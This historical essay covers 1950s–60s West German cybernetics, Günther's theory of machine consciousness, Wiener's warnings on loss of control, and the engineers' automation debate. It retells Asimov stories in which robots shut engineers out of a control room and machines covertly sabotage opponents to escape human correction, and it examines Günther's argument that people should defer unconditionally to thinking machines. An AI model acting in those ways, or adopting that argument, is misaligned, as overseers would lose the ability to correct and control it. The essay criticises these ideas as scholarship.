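# West German cybernetics and the question of machine superiority, 1950s and 1960s

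## Cybernetics in the early Federal Republic, and four claims about machines

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, and over the next 25 years engineers, biologists, economists and philosophers applied its vocabulary to factories, nervous systems, languages and societies. In the young Federal Republic of Germany, it also contributed to a debate among a few writers about whether automata (machines that take in, process and give out information without a human at each step) could equal the people who build them, surpass them or escape their control. The two main figures were the engineer Karl Steinbuch and the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who lived in the United States but published much of his work in German.

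### Feedback and information

A household thermostat illustrates most of the basic ideas of cybernetics. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees. When its thermometer shows that the room has cooled to 19.5, a switch starts the boiler and the radiators warm the room. At 20.5 the switch stops the boiler and the room begins to cool again. The return of the system's output, warmth, to its input, the thermometer, is called feedback, and the system uses it to correct its own behaviour. Nobody has to predict how cold the night will be or whether a window will be open, because the device responds to the actual temperature.

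The boiler has to supply a good deal of energy as heat, but the signal from the thermometer needs hardly any. The signal only has to convey one of two messages, "on" or "off". Claude Shannon, the American engineer who published his theory of communication in the same year as Wiener's book, measured information by choices of this kind. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, and a choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries three bits. The measure leaves out meaning. Wiener also used the word "information" more loosely. In a passage that Brain Pickings (2018) reprints, he called it the content of our exchange with the outer world as we adjust to it and make our adjustment felt.

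A thermostat can fail in two ways. If the radiators stay hot long after the boiler stops, the correction comes too late and the room gets too warm. If someone puts a candle under the thermometer, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold, even though every part of the device is working as intended. The thermostat regulates the temperature at the thermometer, which is usually but not necessarily the temperature the owner cares about.

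This description fits a body that keeps itself at 37 degrees as well as it fits a machine. The historian Philipp Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, describes cybernetics as a theoretical programme that studies only a system's function, whatever the system consists of. Researchers could analyse organisms as if they were control circuits, or build circuits that did what organisms do. Cybernetics never became a discipline of its own, and institutes with "cybernetics" in their names often had little in common. In *Probleme der Automation*, the economist Hans Schachtschabel (1965) still found no binding definition. He quoted Steinbuch, who called cybernetics a collection of models for thinking about the processing and transmission of messages and about regulation, together with their use inside and outside engineering. He also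 quoted Helmar Frank, another German cyberneticist, who called it the theory or technology of messages, their conversion and the systems that convert them.

### How the subject reached West Germany

Wiener's *Cybernetics* was published in Paris, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and New York in 1948 (Monoskop). At first, cybernetics was confined to a small circle of British and American scientists and some émigrés, who met at the Macy conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953. *Die Transformation des Humanen* (Hagner and Hörl 2008) dates its wider spread in Europe to the second half of the 1950s.

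Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for the general public, appeared in Frankfurt in 1952 as *Mensch und Menschmaschine*, and a Berlin edition followed in 1958. The German translation of *Cybernetics* came only in 1963, so readers without English had Wiener's book on society, with its warnings, about a decade before the technical one. Both books became standard references in the debates on automation in East and West Germany, according to Schwarz (2015) in *‚Werkzeuge der Geschichte‘*, and writers in both states applied the idea of feedback from machines to the economy and society.

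Cybernetics also had a German forerunner in Hermann Schmidt, a Berlin engineer who had worked out a general theory of regulation during the war, independently of Wiener. A collected edition of Schmidt's texts includes an essay on control engineering and its economic, social and cultural effects, and another on the development of technology as a phase in the transformation of man. It also includes his review of *Mensch und Menschmaschine* and an obituary of Wiener. An engineer who knew Schmidt's work would have found an American book on control in organisms and machines less novel than its publishers suggested.

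A working group at the Technical University of Stuttgart took up cybernetics, and the philosopher Max Bense, who taught there, gave it a cultural meaning. Bense thought that because cybernetics abstracts from concrete things, it could cover both natural and social phenomena and remove the opposition between nature and mind. He thought this might make a coherent culture possible again after the barbarism of the Nazi years. The philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen saw cybernetics as the latest step in a much older process in which tools had relieved people of physical effort. Cybernetic machines, he thought, would now relieve them of mental effort too.

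According to Hagner and Hörl, cybernetics was welcome because the Holocaust had discredited the biological picture of man, with its talk of breeding and elimination, and cybernetics offered a technical picture to replace it. In West Germany it also promised some relief from a past that was still close. This explanation fits Bense rather well but Steinbuch less well, since Steinbuch came to the subject through industrial work on telephone switching and computers.

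### Steinbuch and Günther

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was born in Stuttgart and trained there as a physicist. He had belonged to the National Socialist German Students' League and the Nazi Party, which the historian Anton F. Guhl covers in a 2020 article on Steinbuch's later turn to the political right. He took his doctorate in 1944 with a thesis on rotating bodies suspended in viscous fluids. Aumann recounts that he headed development at the Stuttgart computer firm Standard Elektrik Lorenz from 1948 to 1958, where he built a system that automated ordering and dispatch for the mail-order company Quelle. Aumann credits him with introducing the word *Informatik*, now the German name for computer science, in connection with this project. In 1958 he took a chair at the Technical University of Karlsruhe. There he developed the learning matrix, a circuit that learns to link patterns of features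 with meanings, and then spent more and more of his time on books, lectures and broadcasts for the public.

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) was a pastor's son from Silesia who studied philosophy, comparative religion, Indology and Sinology. The biographical sketch by Kronthaler (2014), in *anmerkungen zu »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen« und zu seinem Autor Gotthard Günther*, gives the main dates. Günther took his doctorate in Berlin in 1933 with a thesis on Hegel's logic and became Gehlen's assistant in Leipzig in 1935. His wife, who was Jewish, had emigrated in 1933 after the regime barred her from her profession, and he followed her to Italy in 1937. They reached the United States by way of South Africa in 1940 and became citizens in 1948. Günther held no regular chair in these years and lived partly on research grants, one of which he received thanks to a recommendation from the logician Kurt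 Gödel. Guest lectures in Hamburg in 1955 led to his book *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines", 1957). In 1961 he became a research professor at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Urbana, Illinois. After retiring he moved to Hamburg, where he taught until his death.

### Four claims

People who argued about "electronic brains" in the 1950s and 1960s often moved from one assertion to another as if they were the same. At least four are in play:

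- Equality: machines can do any mental task that a person can do.
- Consciousness: machines can be aware of something, or even of themselves.
- Superiority: machines can exceed humans in intellectual ability generally, and not only in single tasks.
- Loss of control: people can reach a state in which they no longer understand, correct or stop what machines do.

Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false, as two invented cases show. Suppose an automaton translates, keeps accounts, proves theorems and writes verse, always about as well as an ordinary person and never better. It has no inner life and can be switched off. Only the claim of equality is true of it. Suppose another machine has the awareness of a mouse. It feels warmth and something like hunger, but it cannot add and it stays in its box. This machine is conscious but has none of the other three properties.

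A machine could be superior to people in general without equalling them at every task. It might outdo the best human minds in science, law and strategy but be unable to tell from a friend's face that a remark has hurt. Such a machine would fail the strict test of equality and still be the better intellect by any reasonable measure. If it also felt nothing, and only answered questions whose answers people then checked, it would be neither conscious nor out of control.

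People can lose control of a machine that has very little intelligence. If a missile system fires within ninety seconds of a radar alarm and cannot recall its missiles, its owners lose control of it the first time a flock of geese sets off the alarm.

The claims may still be connected in practice. A machine cleverer than its supervisors is presumably harder to supervise, but an author who moves from one claim to the next has to argue for the connection. Even a perfect proof that machines lack consciousness would not settle the other three claims, yet the most common shortcut of the period was to argue that machines cannot really think or feel and so can neither overtake us nor endanger us. On Kronthaler's account, Günther denied that machines could be self-conscious, but not that they could be capable. He held that engineers could go on transferring processes of thought to machines without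 ever reaching a final limit, but that self-consciousness, a person's awareness of himself as the one who thinks, would always lie beyond mechanisation.

Arguments for machine superiority often support a narrower claim than they appear to. Schachtschabel reports that the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer faulted the brain for taking in too few facts, forgetting them too soon, giving way to emotion and to the associations of words, and getting tired. Beer wanted to build machines without these defects. Such a machine would outperform people in each of these respects, but that alone would not make it superior in general.

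### Wiener's warnings

German authors who wanted to think about loss of control could draw on Wiener (1950). *The Human Use of Human Beings* compares a machine that learns, and decides based on what it has learned, to the djinnee in a bottle from the fairy tale. Wiener warns that anyone who finds the djinnee had better leave it there, and that nothing obliges such a machine to decide as we would have done. The psychologist Steven Pinker reads this passage as an early warning about what is now called the value-alignment problem, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people actually want. Wiener claims much less about consciousness. When machines behave in some respects like organisms, he thinks we can choose whether to extend the word "life" to include them or define it more narrowly, much as biologists had to choose with viruses.

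Wiener gave the fuller argument ten years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture printed in *Science*. He attacks the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain open to human correction. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program at IBM. The program gives numerical weights to features such as the pieces won and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. From time to time it stops playing, goes through the record of past games and looks for the weighting that would have corresponded best to the games won. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

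Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. This is true only in a limited sense, since the programmer could no longer predict the machine's play or beat it but could still switch it off. The example refutes the slogan that only what was put into a machine can be taken out, and it shows superiority in one game, but it does not yet show a machine that nobody can stop.

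In the stronger part of his argument, Wiener grants that people may well be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its work. Control is a feedback process and needs information as much as a switch. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he no longer senses the position of his body. An operator with his hand on the switch is just as helpless if he learns too late that he should have used it. The owner of a bottle factory run for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

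The other half of Wiener's warning is that a machine may be given the wrong goal, as in the bottle factory. His gravest example is nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. Wiener therefore argues that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its users must be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

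A machine is dangerous only when it pursues a bad goal too fast for people to correct it. Speed does no harm if the goal is right. The problem of speed corresponds to the thermostat's late correction, and the bad goal to the candle under the thermometer. A machine need not be conscious or cleverer than its owner to be dangerous in this way.

Another argument in the article, about slavery, does depend on intelligence. A master wants his slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener holds that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many learned Greek slaves must have steered their Roman owners. He argues that as machines work at higher levels, they come closer to the dominance over people that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century. This route to loss of control is much more speculative, because it assumes that machine intelligence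 brings with it something like a slave's own interests, and Wiener gives no reason to think so. He sees no definite limit to the levels of reasoning that engineers might build into machines, but he does not expect general superiority soon, because he thinks the brain will remain better at some level for a long time.

He kept to this view in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report a few weeks before his death in 1964. He said that machines were certainly not learning more than people yet, and would not for a long time, if ever. But he still saw a definite danger that machines would get the upper hand because of intellectual laziness. People who worshipped gadgets or shrank from making decisions would leave choices to the machine that people could still make better.

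## Gotthard Günther's afterword to Asimov's robot stories, 1952

Günther presented his theory of thinking machines to German readers in an afterword to a science fiction book. In 1952 the publisher Karl Rauch launched a series of American science fiction, edited by Günther, which sold so badly that it ended after four volumes. One of them was *Ich, der Robot*, the German edition of *I, Robot* (1950) by the American biochemist and writer Isaac Asimov. It contains nine linked stories about robots and the people who manage them. Günther's afterword, *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"), is mostly about how a machine might become conscious and why he thought that none could ever be conscious of itself. It barely discusses Asimov until the last pages.

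### Two kinds of machine

For Günther, a machine is a tool that has become independent within certain limits. An ape that reaches for a banana with a stick has, in his view, only lengthened its arm, but a person who pushes a lever under a boulder has placed a piece of his own intelligence in the outside world, where the ratio between the lever's long and short arms multiplies his force. Over time, such tools come to depend less on their users. The lever still needs someone to press it down, but a stream drives the mill wheel, and a thermostat does not even need an operator.

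Günther calls machines that work through moving parts "Archimedean" or classical, after the principle of the lever. They are modeled on the human arm and deliver work. He sees no difference in principle between a Rolls-Royce and a tree trunk used as a roller. The "second" machine, which he calls trans-classical, is modeled on the brain and delivers information. It takes in data from the outside world, processes them and can pass the result to a classical machine as a steering signal.

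Günther's example of the brain's work is a driver in city traffic. Under the rules, green means go, but the junction ahead is still full of cars, so the driver brakes, following an instruction he has produced himself from the rules and what he sees. Günther thinks that the calculators of his day only transform information people have given them, whereas a real mechanical brain would have to produce its own, as the driver does. He adds that producing information presupposes consciousness.

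Günther gives no argument for this last step, and one of his own examples counts against it. He mentions American traffic lights that change according to which street has more cars waiting. These lights also combine a general rule with the situation at the junction, yet he treats them as ordinary automatic machines. Driverless taxis now brake for a blocked junction, and few people think the taxis are conscious. But because Günther accepts the step, he thinks engineers can build the second machine only if they can build consciousness.

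### Consciousness by feedback

Günther does not think engineers can reach this goal by adding one ability after another. He grants that the newest machines had the mechanical preconditions for memory, learning and pattern recognition. He also mentions a device by Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, no larger than a television set, that checked logical inferences. But Plato had remarked that the Trojan Horse did not become conscious just because it had conscious Greeks inside. Günther argues that a collection of mental functions also needs something that joins them into a unit and something of a higher logical type that controls the unit.

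His scheme therefore has three parts. System I contains the mechanisms that perceive, remember and count. Even if it stored everything that anyone could perceive about a crocodile, it would have only data and no concept of a crocodile. System II follows ordinary logic and assigns all these data to a single object. System III controls the other two and follows a many-valued logic, which has more truth values than true and false. Systems I and II send it their information. Because its laws differ from theirs, it alters the information, much as coloured spectacles alter a view, and sends it back. Günther expected consciousness to arise in a zone between Systems I and II, where this information returns.

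Günther's later magazine article *The Soul of a Robot* (1955) gives an example of such a logic. He writes 1 for true and 2 for false. In ordinary logic, "the sun shines and the wind blows" is true only if both halves are true, so its value is always the higher of the two numbers. Günther adds a third value, 3, and keeps the rule, so that 1 and 2 give 2, while 2 and 3 give 3. He calls this the robot's own "and". If 2 instead takes precedence over 3, and 3 over 1, the result is a different truth table, which he regards as the human "and" translated into the robot's logic. He concludes that a three-valued brain could hold several meanings of "and", while a human brain has only one.

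The third value's contribution is unclear. Günther tells his readers not to try to understand the table, because it is only a mechanical pattern for the robot to follow. But an ordinary two-valued computer can follow the same pattern by storing the table's nine lines and looking them up. If feedback through such a logic is enough for consciousness, an ordinary computer could be conscious too, which Günther denied. Otherwise, consciousness must depend on something other than the third value, and he does not identify it.

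Another weakness of the scheme is Günther's assumption that consciousness will occur once engineers have met all the conditions for it. He reasons that, in all scientific experience, an event occurs when its conditions are complete, but this supports his assumption only if his list of conditions is complete. He gets the list from a definition of consciousness as information that refers back to itself in altered form, and he defends the definition by saying that nobody has ever been able to imagine consciousness as anything else.

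A robot built on this plan would be what Günther calls a "hundred-per-cent extrovert". It would be as dimly conscious as an animal or a newborn child, although it could do calculus. It would know nothing of its own mechanisms or the logic that joins them, so it could never write a book about the theory of its own thinking. Its "I" would lie in the engineer who designed it. Günther expects the objection that the engineer's self is not the robot's own. He answers that the distinction between "own" and "other" is better suited to toothbrushes, and that all selves are metaphysically identical.

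### The metalanguage argument

Günther thought it was an open question whether anyone could build a conscious machine, but he considered it proved that nobody could ever build a self-conscious one. His proof depends on the idea of a metalanguage, a language used to talk about another language. In a German grammar for English readers, for example, English is the metalanguage and German is the object language.

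He took the idea from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who used it to define truth. The sentence "this sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. To avoid such contradictions, Tarski defined truth for one language in another, richer one, called the metalanguage. Tarski explains in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) that a language is a metalanguage only in relation to the language it describes. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a further language above it, and so on up a hierarchy.

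Günther relies on four orders of language from Tarski's long paper on truth, which appeared in German in 1935. They differ in what their variables can stand for. A variable may stand for an individual thing, such as this crocodile, for a class of things, such as crocodiles, for a class of classes, and so on upwards. The four orders are:

- First order: all variables belong to a single category.
- Second order: there are several categories, but only a finite number.
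- Third order: there are infinitely many categories, but the variables stay below a fixed level.
- Fourth order: the variables can be of any level.

Günther says that existing calculators follow first-order logic, and that a scientist can define plain consciousness in third-order logic. He calls the fourth order a universal language, in which people can speak about everything if they tolerate paradoxes. He also places all developed everyday languages, with their words "I" and "self", in the fourth order.

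The argument then runs as follows:

1. To build a mechanical brain, a designer has to describe it in a language that is a metalanguage for the one in which the brain thinks.
2. A language in which "I", "you" and "self" are logically relevant terms is of the highest possible order, so it has no metalanguage above it.
3. If the designer gives the brain such a language, he has no language left in which to design it. If he keeps that language for himself, he can give the brain only a lower one, without those words.
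4. A brain that cannot form the concept of self-consciousness has no self-consciousness.
5. Therefore nobody can ever construct a self-conscious robot.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is doubtful that a designer has to describe the brain's thinking in a richer language than the brain's own. An engineer who builds a telephone exchange describes switches and currents, and he does not need a richer language than the subscribers, who may use the exchange to talk about God or themselves. An exchange does not think, but the same distinction applies to a brain. A description of all its cells and their connections would belong to physics and would not need the word "I". Tarski's metalanguage has a narrower purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, it has to contain the axioms needed to define truth for the object language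 and to justify the definition. An engineer can make a machine work without defining truth for its sentences.

Machines that learn raise another objection. In Wiener's draughts example, the programmer did not choose the weights with which the program beat him. A machine might acquire concepts in the same way, without its designer describing them in any language. Günther could have raised this objection himself, since he reports a proposal by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories for a mechanical brain that learns slowly, forgets and contains an element of chance. By 1955 he was writing about machines that people might no longer fully understand, in an essay reprinted in the collection *Homunkulus versus ROBOT* (2013).

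Parents produce self-conscious beings without any metalanguage. Günther could correctly reply that parents do not design their children, but then his argument shows only that nobody can design a self-conscious mind in advance. A self-conscious machine might still develop out of a simpler one that somebody had built.

The idea of a highest language is also open to doubt. The 1935 edition that Günther cites ends with a postscript in which Tarski rejected the theory of categories behind the fourfold division. *Tarski's Recantation*, a study of the postscript, also finds a deeper change in it, away from the universalism of the founders of modern logic. Logicians still disagree about how much the postscript achieves, but it allows languages of still higher order, so the fourth kind is not the highest. The pronoun "I" also plays no part in a classification by variables. Günther puts everyday language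 at the top because people can use it to speak about itself. But as Sloman points out in *Tarski, Frege and the Liar Paradox*, this property means that English contains its own metalanguage. If so, an engineer could describe an English-speaking robot in English.

Günther makes two more arguments. The first is that concepts such as "I" lead to paradoxes, and that nobody can build a paradox as a technical object. An electric doorbell is a fair counterexample. When current flows, a magnet pulls the contact open, which stops the current, and a spring then closes the contact again. Describing the contact as permanently open or permanently closed leads to a contradiction, but the bell still works. Günther's second argument is that if the designer and the robot spoke the same language, they would be intellectual equals, which he calls absurd. But whether machines can equal people is one of the questions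 in dispute, and he cannot settle it by calling one answer absurd.

Experiments on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now bear on his claim that a robot could never reflect on its own thinking. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. Song, Hu and Mahowald, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), found no sign of such introspection when they compared other models' judgements about sentences with the probabilities those models assigned to them. Neither study shows that a machine experiences an "I", but Günther's extrovert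 robot could not have reported its internal states even unreliably.

### The article in *Startling Stories*

Günther claimed less when he wrote for American readers. His *Can Mechanical Brains Have Consciousness?*, published in the pulp magazine *Startling Stories* in 1953, explains the theory with a simpler picture. A cinema screen reflects a film to the audience, but only the audience is conscious of it. In the brain, he says, by contrast, the message "a rose" reaches an inner screen without becoming conscious, travels on to a deeper part of the brain and returns to the screen as "I see a rose". There it meets the memory of the original message. The brain tries to match the two and fails, because nothing in the first message corresponds to "I see". According to Günther, consciousness arises from this failed match.

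Günther argues that a genuine mechanical brain would be conscious, because engineers can build any process that an exact logic describes, but that no existing design leads to one. He therefore rejects both the popular opinion that machines can never think because consciousness comes from a divine soul and the opinion that existing computers will learn to think with time and patience. The calculators of the day contained only fragments of logic and left the rest to their operators. He compares them to a horse in a folk tale whose miserly owner cut off its head to save on feed and was surprised when its legs stopped running. A thinking machine would have to contain a complete system of logic and do its own coding.

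Günther allows that such calculators might one day surpass the corresponding functions of the human brain "beyond all imagination" and still have no consciousness. He thus separates superiority from consciousness, at least for single functions. But he does not consider what it would mean for people to depend on such machines.

The metalanguage argument does not appear in the article. Günther writes that his theory does not yet cover self-consciousness, and says only that in his opinion nobody will ever fully reproduce it. He thinks that "carefully isolated fractions" of it might be possible in a very distant future. He also accepts that a conscious machine would share the pitfalls of human thinking, including logical paradoxes, although he had argued a year earlier that nobody could build a paradox. He may have left the argument out because it was too technical for a magazine, but this would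 not explain why he softened the conclusion. He did not give up the argument for good, since he reprinted the afterword containing it in the 1963 edition of his book on machine consciousness.

In *The Blind Spot of Artificial Intelligence* (1999), von Goldammer praises Günther's article as avant-garde and complains that AI researchers had failed to see self-reference as a problem of logic. It is a problem of logic, but neither he nor Günther shows that engineers have to solve it before a machine can refer to itself.

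### Asimov's laws and the rule of the machines

In Asimov's stories, the manufacturer builds the Three Laws into every robot. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law. In many of the plots, the laws conflict or have unexpected consequences.

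Günther takes the theme of the book to be that a conscious machine needs a moral code. He also claims that engineers could not build such a machine without one, because thinking presupposes spontaneity and spontaneity needs ethical guidelines. But building ethics into a machine, he says, leads to all sorts of difficulties, which the stories illustrate very amusingly. This is the closest the afterword comes to the problem now called alignment. Günther sees that the rules have to be inside the machine and that it is hard to put them there, but he analyses none of the difficulties. His claim that a conscious machine cannot exist without ethics is also hard to reconcile with his comparison of the robot's consciousness to that of an animal, since animals act spontaneously without a moral code.

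One of the stories he criticises is "Reason". On a space station that beams energy to Earth, two engineers assemble a robot, QT-1, to run the station. QT-1 refuses to believe that such feeble creatures made it. It concludes that the station's energy converter is its creator, wins over the other robots and shuts the men out of the control room. When a storm threatens to throw the beam off course and devastate part of the Earth, QT-1 holds it steady. The engineers decide that the robot's beliefs do not matter.

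Günther declares QT-1 technically impossible. He argues that a mechanical brain thinks with thought borrowed from its designer, so it must contain the information that the designer made it and how he did so. Thoughts that contradict this information could not arise. But Günther also says that the robot can know nothing of its own mechanisms, which conflicts with his argument if the robot is conscious of the information about its origin. If it is not conscious of that information, it is unclear why it could not reason as QT-1 does. Asimov had also foreseen the objection. In the story the engineers assemble another robot in front of QT-1, which accepts that they did so but answers that they merely put together parts its Master made.

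The last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is about loss of control. Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. When small production errors appear, the head of the world government suspects sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines cause the errors on purpose, so that people who oppose them lose their influence. The Machines have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole and have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them. People can no longer overrule them or know where they are leading humanity, and Calvin thinks this may be wonderful.

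Günther accepts most of Asimov's poetic licence but not this ending, in which mankind abdicates and robots take over the direction of history. He writes that a European trained in historical thinking will smile at it, because the ultimate conflicts of history lie too deep ever to appear at the level of machines. He attributes the idea to an American habit of thinking about history like a factory manager who wants to improve production. His objection does not answer the story, because Asimov's Machines decide who produces what and who keeps his job, and people can lose control of those decisions even if the Machines never settle the ultimate conflicts of history.

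A year earlier Günther had taken the rule of machines much more seriously. In September 1951 he finished *Kommentar zu "Wing 4" von Jack Williamson*, a commentary for the German edition of Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, another volume in the series. In the novel a huge mechanical brain on a distant planet controls a race of robots that serve and protect people so thoroughly that hardly anyone can make a free decision. Günther did not expect such a brain soon. He quoted an American specialist's estimate that the brain of a robot able to beat most human chess players would be as big as the Empire State Building and need all the water of Niagara Falls to cool it.

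Günther had no doubt that machines could outdo people in some kinds of thinking. He illustrated this with a Lewis Carroll puzzle that has ten premises about cats, kangaroos and animals that gaze at the moon. Each premise is simple, but hardly anyone can work out in their head that the speaker always avoids kangaroos. In Günther's view, people would build a mechanical brain because it was better at such problems, just as they build cars because cars are faster than legs. If it were superior in practically everything except creative vision, he wrote, people would be handing over an essential part of their freedom to it, including the freedom to go on thinking something false when the machine already had the right answer.

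Günther recognises that totalitarian states make the same demand, and he even accepts the principle that an individual has no right to error against an objectively established truth. On the view he finds in Williamson's novel, these states go wrong by letting a dictator or a party decide what is true, since they are only human. Günther argues that a machine could not lie, because lying is an act of will and machines have no will. It could not reason falsely either, because engineers could build it to break down before it let a contradiction pass. On this argument, people can trust a thinking machine unconditionally, as far as thinking goes, and ought to give way to it.

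Some of this is Günther's interpretation of the novel, but he also defends the conclusion as his own view. One character tries to add a clause to the robots' directive forbidding them to restrain anyone against his will. Günther calls a freedom that needs such a clause pure caprice. He compares the character to a merchant who buys a calculating machine and then does all his sums in his head because he does not trust it.

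The comparison fails because the merchant wants correct sums and the machine delivers them. A machine free of lies and contradictions can still have the wrong goal, as Wiener's bottle factory was meant to show. A machine given the rule that nobody may come to harm can conclude, without any logical error, that nobody may climb a mountain, and the clause that Günther mocked would have let people refuse such a ban.

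## Fear of the electronic brain among engineers, philosophers and novelists, 1950–1965

Probably few West Germans read Günther's argument that people ought to give way to a thinking machine, since the series in which it appeared sold so badly. Many more came across the "electronic brain" in newspapers, at union meetings or in popular books such as Rolf Strehl's *Die Roboter sind unter uns* ("The Robots Are Among Us", 1952). The public argument was mostly about factories. In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, the historian Martina Hessler (2015) traces it through the engineers' journal, union publications and the press. She finds that people feared losing their jobs and also their rank above machines. Since Descartes, philosophers had conceded that the body resembles a machine and had based man's special position on his mind, but now a machine seemed able to do the mind's work too.

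The fear arose before West German factories had automated much. Contemporaries complained that the debate lacked facts, and at first it drew its examples mainly from the United States. Unemployment was low, and in 1958 the weekly *Die Zeit* described the public mood as a sort of lethargic calm, but prominent people were less calm. Siegfried Balke, the federal minister for atomic affairs, spoke of a "transcendental fright" at automation. Hans Luther, who had been chancellor in the 1920s, recalled that the dinosaurs had enormous bodies and tiny heads, and asked whether people might perish in the same way if machines left their heads with nothing to do. The American union leader Walter Reuther told German unionists in 1956 that automation replaced human judgement with mechanical judgement, and that engineers could make the mechanical kind infallible. Reuther's claim matters most for the question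 of control, because people would have no reason to overrule a machine if its judgement were infallible.

The philosopher Max Bense thought that the decisive technical event of the age was the construction of large computers, not the invention of the atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in Wolfgang Baranowsky's *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, he argues that with these machines technology has broken more deeply than before into social and intellectual life. The bomb changed what states could do to each other, whereas a machine that calculates, plans and translates could change what millions of people do all day. Bense was comparing the reach of the two inventions, and could still have thought the bomb much more dangerous.

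### The engineers' defence of man

In a journal published by the Association of German Engineers (VDI), engineers and a few guests from other fields discussed during the 1950s what automation would do to man. Some began with his defects compared with machines, which worked faster, more evenly and more precisely, and did not get tired. The American automation expert John Diebold, whom the engineers liked to cite, considered man rather inadequately constructed for industrial tasks. One contributor described the ideal factory as one that starts at the press of a button and runs without human help until someone presses another. In 1954 O. Kroh wrote in the journal that a technical device could undoubtedly replace a human being in principle, even in some rational and mental work.

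According to Hessler, the engineers soon stopped talking like this, because it had become unacceptable to say that machines would replace people as controllers. They promised instead that automation would raise the worker's position, and drew on three older ways of thinking.

Engineers described automation partly as a relation between master and servant. Marx had complained that the factory turned the worker into an appendage of the machine, but in their account the automated machine was a tireless slave and the man at the control panel was its master. Anton Steeger wrote in 1956 that automation would make man the ruler of the machine again, after a period when he had sometimes seemed its slave. Balke assured readers that man's mechanical creatures would not dethrone him.

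Engineers also hoped to master technology as such. After two world wars, industrialised killing and Hiroshima, many people felt that technology was already out of human control, and engineers wrote that they were being blamed. The automated factory gave them a peaceful example of a person controlling a powerful apparatus. Hessler thinks this explains why engineers wrote so much about the nature of man, while the unions kept largely to wages, retraining and working hours.

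The engineers also appealed to the old idea that man is essentially mind. They argued that machines would take over only routine mental work and that automated plants would need highly trained "worker-engineers", so automation would free people for creative work and bring them closer to what they really were.

Hessler seems right to read all this as an effort to legitimise automation and calm people down. But her examples suggest that the two ways of talking overlapped more than her account of a change implies. Kroh's 1954 article, which presents human beings as replaceable, also calls on readers to become aware of man's special position in the world. Steeger promised workers mastery in 1956, and a year later he said the aim of automation was to run as many operations as possible without people. These statements are compatible if the promise covered only the people who still had jobs in the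 plant. When a plant replaces 200 workers with five technicians, it uses as few people as it can, and the five may well have better jobs than the 200 had.

This defence against the fear of thinking machines had a weakness that its proponents could have seen at the time. They defined the human part of the work as whatever was not routine, but work counted as routine once a machine could do it, so each new machine could erode the special position of humans. Hessler cites a study by Jan Müggenburg and Claus Pias that finds the same move in the American debate of the 1960s, where the specifically human was whatever nobody had yet mechanised. Balke, who used the engineers' rhetoric himself, also made fun of it, remarking that by an unwritten law speakers on festive occasions bowed to the mind and affirmed that man must of course be at the centre of everything.

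### The man at the control panel

Newspapers, sociologists and union authors described the new master differently. In their accounts, he sat alone in front of his instruments and did nothing for hours, but had to stay alert in case something went wrong. Luther, following the French sociologist Georges Friedmann, called this underemployment that demanded extreme nervous concentration. *Der Spiegel* reported that enforced idleness made workers feel guilty. Some firms let their workers play table tennis or breed fish in private aquariums. Steelworkers told the magazine that they would rather go home in a shirt wet with sweat than press buttons.

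These critics worried about the worker's nerves and self-respect, but their descriptions also raise a problem of control that the engineers' picture of the ruler at his panel leaves out. If a plant runs perfectly for three months and then a valve sticks, the man on duty has to notice it, understand what is happening and choose the right lever within a minute or two, after three months without practice. The better the automation works, the less practice he gets. He has the authority to stop the plant and a switch to do it with, but he may lack the information and skill to use it in time, like Wiener's patient who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. Engineers who called the supervisor a master were describing his place in the hierarchy, which does not guarantee that he can intervene.

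Some union authors doubted even the hierarchy. Günter Friedrichs wrote in 1968 that the talk of liberation for creative work might contain some truth in the very long run, but he repeated Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He expected automation to move some workers up and others down.

### Robert Sauer on the limits of computers

The mathematician Robert Sauer gave the most careful statement of the view that computers would remain tools. On 2 December 1961 he addressed the public session of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, which had just set up a commission for electronic computing. *Rechenautomaten, ihr Leistungsvermögen und seine Grenzen* (Sauer, 1962) explains what computers are, what they can do and what their limits are.

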